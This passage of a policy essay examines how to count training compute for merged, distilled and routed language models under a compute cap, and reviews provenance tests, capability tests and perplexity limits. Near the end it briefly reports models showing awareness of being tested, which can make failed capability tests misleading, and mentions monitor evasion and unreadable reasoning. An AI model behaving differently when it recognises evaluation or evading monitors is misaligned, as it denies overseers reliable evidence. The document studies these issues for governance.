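Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models to measure how merging scales. Their base models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and they merged up to nine specialists in mathematics, science and code. They fitted this formula for the average error in predicting text:

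L = L* + B / N^β + A / (N^γ · (k + b))

N is the number of parameters in the base model, and k is the number of specialists merged. The other letters are constants, and b is small. The first two terms together give the error that would remain no matter how many specialists the developer merged. That error falls as the base model grows. The last term shrinks as k rises.

If b is close to zero, going from one specialist to two halves the last term. Going from nine to ten reduces it by only a ninetieth of its value with one specialist. The measurements fit this pattern: five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave about 90%. Benchmark scores levelled off even earlier, at around three specialists in the tests on Llama models.

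The size of the base model mattered much more. With nine specialists, the average error fell from 0.739 for the smallest base model to 0.430 for one with 32 billion parameters.

The compute used to train the specialists grows in proportion to their number, but the benefit of each new one shrinks quickly, so a count that adds every specialist's training will overstate the gain from the later ones. It may also omit the training of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the solutions that Wang and colleagues used to train their specialists. Only a full-ancestry count would include R1's training.

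### Three totals for one merged model

Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A developer makes four specialists from it, using 10^23 FLOP for each, and averages their weights. The cap is 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Total in FLOP | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the four whole models | 4 × (9 × 10^23) | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Count the shared base once and add the branches | 8 × 10^23 + 4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
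| Take the largest constituent | 8 × 10^23 + 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | Yes |

Only the largest-constituent rule lets the model through. Adding whole models counts the base's training four times, although it took place once.

Other kinds of merge separate the rules differently. In the next table, every constituent took 9 × 10^23 FLOP or less.

| What the developer merges | Whole models added | Shared training counted once | Largest constituent |
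|---|---|---|---|
| The last ten checkpoints of one run, saved every 10^22 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| A specialist and its own base | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Four specialists with one base | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Four models with no training in common | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 |

Adding up the full compute of every merged model gives absurd results in the first two rows, because it would make two practices illegal even though neither adds any training. Developers routinely finish training by averaging a run's checkpoints, and Cohere averages a specialist model with its base to recover skills the specialist has lost.

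Repeated merging makes the error worse. For Command A, each of the first six specialists contains the base, and each of the second six contains all of the first six. A rule that added up each model's total compute at both merges would count the pre-training 36 times.

Adding up the full training compute of every merged model would also forbid most of the merges that hobbyists make. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens adds only about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. A merge of twelve such versions would total 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP if each version's full compute were counted, but only slightly more than 7.2 × 10^23 if the base model were counted once.

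Counting shared training only once requires a record of which training runs the merged models have in common. The European Commission includes the training of merged weights in its cumulative count. It does not explicitly tell providers to count a shared base model once, but that is the natural reading because the computation happened once.

It is less clear how the Commission's exemption for tests applies when a developer merges models. Cohere tested many candidate mixtures, using about 500 performance measures, to choose how much each specialist model would contribute, and found that testing took far more computation than merging. The exemption covers purely diagnostic tests, but Cohere's tests helped determine the final weights.

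### Different advice for merged and assembled models

Erben and colleagues recommend counting shared training only once when models are merged. For checkpoints from a single run, a developer adds only the new computation between one checkpoint and the next. For specialist models trained on different data, the developer counts the shared base once and adds the computation unique to each branch.

They give different advice for what they call bootstrapped models, which developers assemble from existing weights, for example as a mixture of experts. They recommend counting only the compute of the largest constituent, because they expect an assembled model to draw mainly on abilities that its parts already have. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined in this way, would then count as 10^25 rather than the 10^26 obtained by adding them up.

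They also warned that this rule could allow "hiding" compute if a developer combined one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They kept the rule because it was practical and they had seen no evidence that this practice would become common or that it used compute efficiently. If such evidence appeared, regulators might have to add up the compute of all the constituent models.

The question about merging ten models of 10^25 FLOP each has more than one reasonable answer, depending on whether they share a base model. If they were trained entirely separately, counting each run once gives 10^26 FLOP. If they share a base that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and each added 10^24, the same method gives 1.9 × 10^25. The largest-constituent rule, which counts only the model with the most compute, gives 10^25 in both cases.

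Applied to the four specialists in the example, the split advice has an odd result:

| How the developer combines the specialists | What the study would count | Result under a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages their weights | The base once, plus all four branches | 1.2 × 10^24, illegal |
| Assembles a mixture of experts | The largest constituent | 9 × 10^23, legal |

The assembled model keeps the specialists' layers intact, so it may well be more capable than the averaged model, which usually loses some of each specialist's ability. A ban that followed this advice could therefore allow the stronger model and forbid the weaker one. Later training of the assembled model would still count, but in this example 10^23 FLOP would remain under the limit.

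Erben and colleagues are stricter when a developer trains separate models for text and images and fuses them before release. They would add the training compute of the two models, so a text model of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and an image model of 3 × 10^23 would come to 1.1 × 10^24, which is over the cap. They do not explain why compute should be added when the fused models handle different media but not when they specialize in different subjects.

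### Whether the totals match ability

Even a total that counts shared training only once can overstate a merged model's capability. Erben and colleagues say that the compute of merged models could accumulate without a proportional rise in capability, and they worry that strict counting might discourage a useful technique. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports a case in which extra training, which would have raised the count, made the merged models worse. Training specialist language models for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their own average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the models merged from them by at least 2.4%.

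There is still a good reason to add the branches' compute: if merging and training in a single run produce similar models, a cap should not allow one and forbid the other. Suppose the developer in the example had trained the base on all four specialists' data in a single run, using the same 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Any cumulative count would give 1.2 × 10^24. Wang and colleagues found that merging performed nearly as well as fine-tuning one model on all the domains together, and Yadav and colleagues found that large merges could do better than such a model on new tasks.

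The largest-constituent rule breaks this equivalence, because the total stays the same whether the developer merges two equal branches or twenty. For a single skill, the uncounted compute matters less than it seems, because adding specialists soon stops helping. It matters more for breadth, because a merge of specialists in code, mathematics and languages can be good at all three when none of the specialists is, and a ban on superintelligence is meant to limit ability across many fields.

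The undercount also grows when developers merge in rounds. Suppose a developer starts with a base model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and merges two rounds of six specialists, as for Command A, with 5 × 10^22 FLOP for each specialist. Counting every run once gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest-constituent rule gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP because it includes only one specialist from each round.

In the original example, the two rules differ by a factor of only 1.33, slightly less than the average gap between hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of a single run's compute. A regulator could reasonably tolerate that difference in a reporting threshold. With ten unrelated models the factor is ten, and a ban has to work in that case too. Counting each run once is the safer default, though it will sometimes forbid a merge that gained little.

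A lineage limit on further training would need the same method. In the earlier example, five companies each trained a separate version of a base model and stayed within the limit of 10^23 FLOP. A model made by merging all five would have 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training and would break the limit. Since merging needs no training run, the law would have to forbid creating or holding the merged weights.

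### Systems that route between separate models

A developer can also keep the four specialists as separate models and combine them only when someone asks a question. A router may send each question to the most suitable specialist, or all four may answer and another program may choose or blend their answers. The second arrangement is called an ensemble. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ensemble combines the outputs of several models each time it runs, whereas a merged model needs no more computing resources to run than one of the models it was made from.

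Adding up the branches' compute and taking the largest constituent's compute both give a total for one set of weights. A routed system has several sets of weights, and connecting them doesn't change any of them. Each specialist in the example has its own total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap, and there is no combined model to count. Erben and colleagues accept this result and would not add up the members' compute, because their framework covers only techniques that change a model's parameters.

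They also argue that an ensemble typically has no abilities beyond those of its members, so it is unlikely to be dangerous if none of them is. This is plausible when a router picks one model to answer, but less so when models divide a long task and correct one another's work, because together they might finish something that none could finish alone.

Routed and merged models also overlap. *Channel Merging* (2024) combined partly merged specialist models with a router that chose between them by task. This system consistently beat the separate models and performed about as well as a router with fully separate ones. A rule that counted the merged weights but ignored the routed system would treat two systems with similar performance differently.

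Aguirre's full-ancestry method might cover some of these systems, since it traces everything that could have changed an output. For an ensemble in which all four specialists answer, it would count the training of all four, a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the base counted once. But his cap applies to the training of a model, so the treaty would have to extend it to systems.

Such an extension would need a clear limit. A company's help desk might forward difficult questions to a rival's model, and a search tool might connect to hundreds of models. Adding up the training compute of every model a product can reach would put many harmless products over the cap, and their totals would change whenever a supplier replaced a model. A regulator could instead test what the connected system can do, or limit the computation used to run it, which grows when several models work on the same question.

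## Checking a model's ancestry and testing its abilities directly

A cumulative or full-ancestry count relies on records of earlier training, most of which only the developers hold. When those records are missing or doubtful, an inspector can look for statistical traces of one model in another. A regulator could also test what the model can do, regardless of its ancestry.

### Which records exist

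To confirm a cumulative total, an inspector has to know how much compute each run used, which weights it started from and where its training text came from.

| Record | What it would confirm | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The chips, hours and tokens used in each run | Developers keep them; the EU can demand them |
| Cloud providers' usage data | The chip-hours each customer used | Exists, but each provider sees only its own machines |
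| Origins of the training data | Which text models wrote, and how much the developer discarded | The EU requires a public summary of training content, which does not give the compute behind it |
| Base models and merged models | Which earlier runs to add | Voluntary labels on sites where developers share models |
| Teachers | Which models taught the student, and their training compute | Buyer and seller each hold part of the record; there is no common register |
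| Meters built into chips | The operations a chip actually performed | No working prototypes |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips by how close they are to working. Monitoring cloud usage data is among the few that regulators could use now, because providers already log chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing and fraud detection. Software has also distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only where customers had no reason to disguise what they were doing.

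A cloud provider's records can still give the wrong total. The hypothetical student in the EU example came to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer had rented every chip from one provider but bought the teacher's text from a rival, the provider's records would show about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. That figure includes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of failed experiments and reward-model training that the EU does not count, and omits the 2 × 10^24 FLOP that the rival used to generate the text.

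Meters inside the chips would cover machines that a company owns as well as those it rents, though even exact meters would not show who wrote the training data. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were designed for debugging and are easy to access through the chip's own software. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would amount to at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

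Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States under Biden's order all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large clusters, comparing the hardware and parameter estimates, and protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may matter most for facts that leave little trace outside the company, such as how much generated text it threw away.

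Some developers are opening their records to outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and says it plans to give resident outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping competitors. A national regulator could read such evidence in confidence, but under a treaty, rival governments would have to accept the inspectors' conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

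### Testing whether two models share weights

If a developer denies using a certain base model, an inspector can compare the two models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the arbitrary order of a network's internal units, the same property that makes unrelated models hard to merge. If one model descends from another, their units still line up. If the models began from separate random weights, units in the same position resemble each other only by coincidence, and shuffling one model's units should not reduce the resemblance.

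The test measures how closely the two models match, then repeats the measurement with many shuffled copies. Two unrelated models would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better than all of 999 shuffled copies. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one model had been fine-tuned on a large amount of text.

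A second version compares how the units respond to the same input, so it also works on models with different architectures. It identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Both versions require the weights of both models, so an inspector would have to get a closed model's weights from its developer.

A match shows that two models have a common origin, but not which came first or how much training followed, both of which a lineage count needs. Five fine-tuned versions of one base would all match one another. A merged model would presumably match the base its specialists shared, but an inspector could not tell from that alone how many specialists went into it, which the count also needs.

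*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell which of two models descends from the other. Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the base model's developer shuffled its training data, an unrelated model should not assign higher probability to the texts that came last. A model that does probably descends from that training run.

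The inspector needs the order of the base model's training data and the probabilities the suspect model gives to those texts, but not the suspect's weights. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the probability of a pattern that strong arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

Another test, described in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), needs only the models' answers. It checks whether a suspect model agrees with a possible parent more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the models that were derived from a suspected parent, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were truly derived.

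These rates would be different in a search where few models descend from the suspected parent. Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 models, of which 20 descend from a certain base model, with a test that finds 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag 17 descendants and about 10 unrelated models. That is a useful shortlist, but more than a third of the models on it would be false positives.

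### Looking for traces of a teacher

A student model that started from random weights shares none with its teacher, so a test for shared weights would correctly find none. Evidence of distillation has to come from the student's behavior or from records of its training data.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a list of candidates using only text the models had written. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech were more useful because students tended to adopt their teachers' patterns. The method assumes the real teacher is on the list, and its results would be weak evidence for banning a model.

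A teacher's owner can make detection much more reliable by watermarking the teacher's output. A watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which readers do not notice but a program can measure. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that a student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same preference. With access to the student's weights, they could detect this with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The method cannot detect the use of a teacher whose owner did not add a watermark.

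Neither method can establish how much the student learned from the teacher, or whether it learned directly. A developer might have unknowingly trained on public web pages that contained the teacher's answers. Under a rule that exempts public text, the teacher's compute would count only if the student learned from the teacher directly.

The teacher's owner can also draw evidence from its own servers, which answered the questions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it uses automated classifiers to look for patterns typical of distillation, including coordinated activity across accounts, and shares what it finds with other companies and the authorities. Google reported the same month that a campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts aimed at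 Gemini's reasoning, and that it had recognised the campaign while it was still under way.

These reports are more useful for finding suspects than for calculating compute. A seller knows how much text a customer received, but not whether the customer trained on it. It also has a commercial interest in accusing its competitors. Still, its logs could supply numbers that the customer cannot know and that inspectors would need to count the compute used to generate the outputs. If 16 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each and came from a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. An inspector with access to both companies could match the seller's logs with the customer's training data.

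### Models that perform too well for their declared compute

Erben and colleagues also describe a cross-check that does not require a suspected parent. The regulator compares a model's performance with that of other models trained with similar compute. A model that performs much better than its declared compute would predict deserves a closer look, because its developer may have left something out of the declaration.

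The check could flag a model that learned from a strong teacher. In the earlier example, a student trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP performed like a model trained without a teacher on 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That gap should be visible. But a better training method would produce the same gap without a teacher. Better data and a better architecture also raise performance without adding operations.

A regulator could keep updating the comparison with newer models so that ordinary progress did not trigger the check. But if many of those models were trained by distillation, the expected score would include its benefit, and the check would stop flagging it. The result also depends on the test, since distillation saves more compute on mathematics than on science questions. A high score is therefore a reason to ask for the training logs, but not enough to conclude that a developer broke the law.

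### How better methods erode a fixed cap

The same progress in methods weakens the cap itself. At the sixfold yearly gain estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the effect on a cap of 10^24 FLOP compounds quickly:

| Years after the cap takes effect | What 10^24 FLOP achieves, measured in first-year FLOP | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
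| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years, the cap would have to be less than half the approval threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. Sixteen H100 chips could do that much computation in about three days, so inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters.

This happens under every counting rule, because a more efficient method reduces the operations needed for the final run, the base model and the teacher alike. A stricter count delays the erosion without stopping it. If distillation is worth a fivefold increase in compute, a rule that prevents developers from using strong teachers sets them back by:

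log 5 / log 6 ≈ 0.9 years

That is about eleven months. At the slower rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold gain each year, it would be almost 18 months. At the faster rate, the 1.33-fold difference between the two ways of counting four merged specialists amounts to about two months.

These figures may overlap. Epoch AI, which published the sixfold estimate, normally excludes synthetic data generation from a model's training compute, so some of what looks like better methods may be computation inherited from other models. A rule that counted this computation would also slow part of the erosion.

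The erosion could also be slower under a low cap than the sixfold figure implies. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers confined to 10^24 FLOP might gain less from methods designed for the largest runs, but they would also have more reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

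More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that pre-training loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. More compute can also lower the loss, so the faster decline does not directly measure efficiency.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

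Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports Kaplan's prediction that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

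The 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws may therefore miss some leading models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June. All of these models would also fall well below Aguirre's example cap of 10^27, unless they had learned from teachers large enough to push their full-ancestry count above it.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be much tighter. If a frontier model took just under 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 and efficiency continued to improve sixfold a year, developers could match it under that cap after about two and a half years. If it took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, they would need less than two years.

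In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models does not rule out the largest ones having used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are roughly three times as efficient. If so, another developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

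The figure also covers only one model's training, which is part of a company's computing. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Limiting the total chips a company may operate would restrict that work, while capping each model's training compute would leave most experiments unrestricted.

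### Testing what the model can do

A capability test gives the same result whether a model's ability came from a teacher, a base model or its own training, so the inspector does not need to know the model's ancestry or convert each source's contribution into FLOP. The EU's power to designate capable models below its compute threshold works on this principle.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a kind of test where novices, some with access to the model and some without, carry out a simulated version of the main steps of a biological attack. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Several developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. A ban could use a similar list, including abilities such as doing AI research without human help.

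Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like those of temperature. A ten-point rise on a benchmark may be a small improvement or a large one, depending on which questions the benchmark contains. A law that forbade models "twice as capable" as today's would therefore have no clear meaning, but one that named particular tasks could at least state what an inspector should look for.

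Tests have to include the tools a model will use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without, and that Anthropic's Claude Code made Claude a far more capable programmer without further training. Direct testing also works for the routed systems that a training count misses, because an inspector can test the whole system. But a later change to the tools can make an earlier result obsolete.

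The main weakness of using tests to enforce a ban is timing. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing at every stage of training and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. Testing saved checkpoints could stop a long reinforcement learning run before it finished. It would work less well for merging, which creates the new model in one step, because an inspector could test every specialist model beforehand and still not know what the merged model could do.

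A failed test is also poor evidence that an ability is absent. The testers may have used the model badly, or the model may behave differently because it recognises the test. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's audits, Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, showed more awareness of being tested than three smaller models from the same generation. The risk of a misleading result grows under a ban because the developer loses the model if it scores too well.

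### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that is available earlier. Perplexity is calculated from the probability p that a base model gave to each token that actually came next in a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so ranking models by either gives the same order.

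Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits on perplexity, along with other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that perplexity reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and could in principle stop pre-training when a model reaches the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

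Perplexity is an attractive measure for a ban because it falls when training methods improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. A fixed limit on perplexity would therefore not loosen as a fixed compute cap does, at least for pre-training.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The most important for counting inherited ability is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

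He also objects that developers could make the figure look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't buy a model for its pre-training loss. To make a capability score look worse, developers would have to weaken the product or lie about it, which an auditor is more likely to discover.

The third is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's audits of four Claude models from one generation, the smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was the most aware of being tested. He also acknowledges that stronger pre-training carries a risk, because it can let models do more reasoning that monitors cannot read.

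Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much improvement a perplexity limit would miss. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens, he estimated that scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models.

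If the same held elsewhere, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, especially if a limit left post-training as the main way to improve. His estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 35% to 75%. Halving the pace might be worthwhile for developers who want more time, but it would not enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Applying one limit to several companies also requires a common test. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, where GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, while Anthropic's chart puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 0.237. The two numbers are on different scales, so they don't show which model is better. An inspector would need one set of texts that no developer had trained on and a standard adjustment for tokens. Ivanov's work on open models suggests the adjustment is feasible.

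### What each test would find in a derived model

Measuring perplexity doesn't require a figure for the teacher's compute, but perplexity reflects what the student inherited only if the teacher influenced pre-training. Capability tests are run on the finished model, so they can cover abilities inherited in any way.

| How the developer made the model | Perplexity of the base model | Capability tests of the finished model |
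|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained it on a teacher's soft labels | Reflects the teacher's help | Reflect it in the skills tested |
| Fine-tuned an existing base on a teacher's answers | Unchanged, because the base is the same | Reflect it in the skills tested |
| Continued pre-training an existing base | Reflects the change if measured again | Reflect it in the skills tested |
| Added reinforcement learning | Unchanged | Reflect it in the skills tested |
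| Merged several specialists | Unchanged if they share a base; no single figure if they do not | Reflect it, but only once the merged model exists |

R1's distilled students illustrate the second row. Each scored much better in mathematics than the model it started from but had the same base perplexity. Measuring perplexity again after fine-tuning would not solve this, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes and can make it worse at predicting ordinary text while making it better at solving problems.

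According to 机器之心, Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Resident evaluators would test unreleased models, and developers would wait for a set period before using a new model for research so that the evaluators had time to finish.

The waiting period would help with merged and distilled models because it starts when the new weights exist, whatever their ancestry. It would need a rule on how much a model must change before the wait starts again, or a developer could face a new delay after every small adjustment. For a ban, the evaluators would also need the power to have a model destroyed, since a developer that had only postponed using it would still have the weights.
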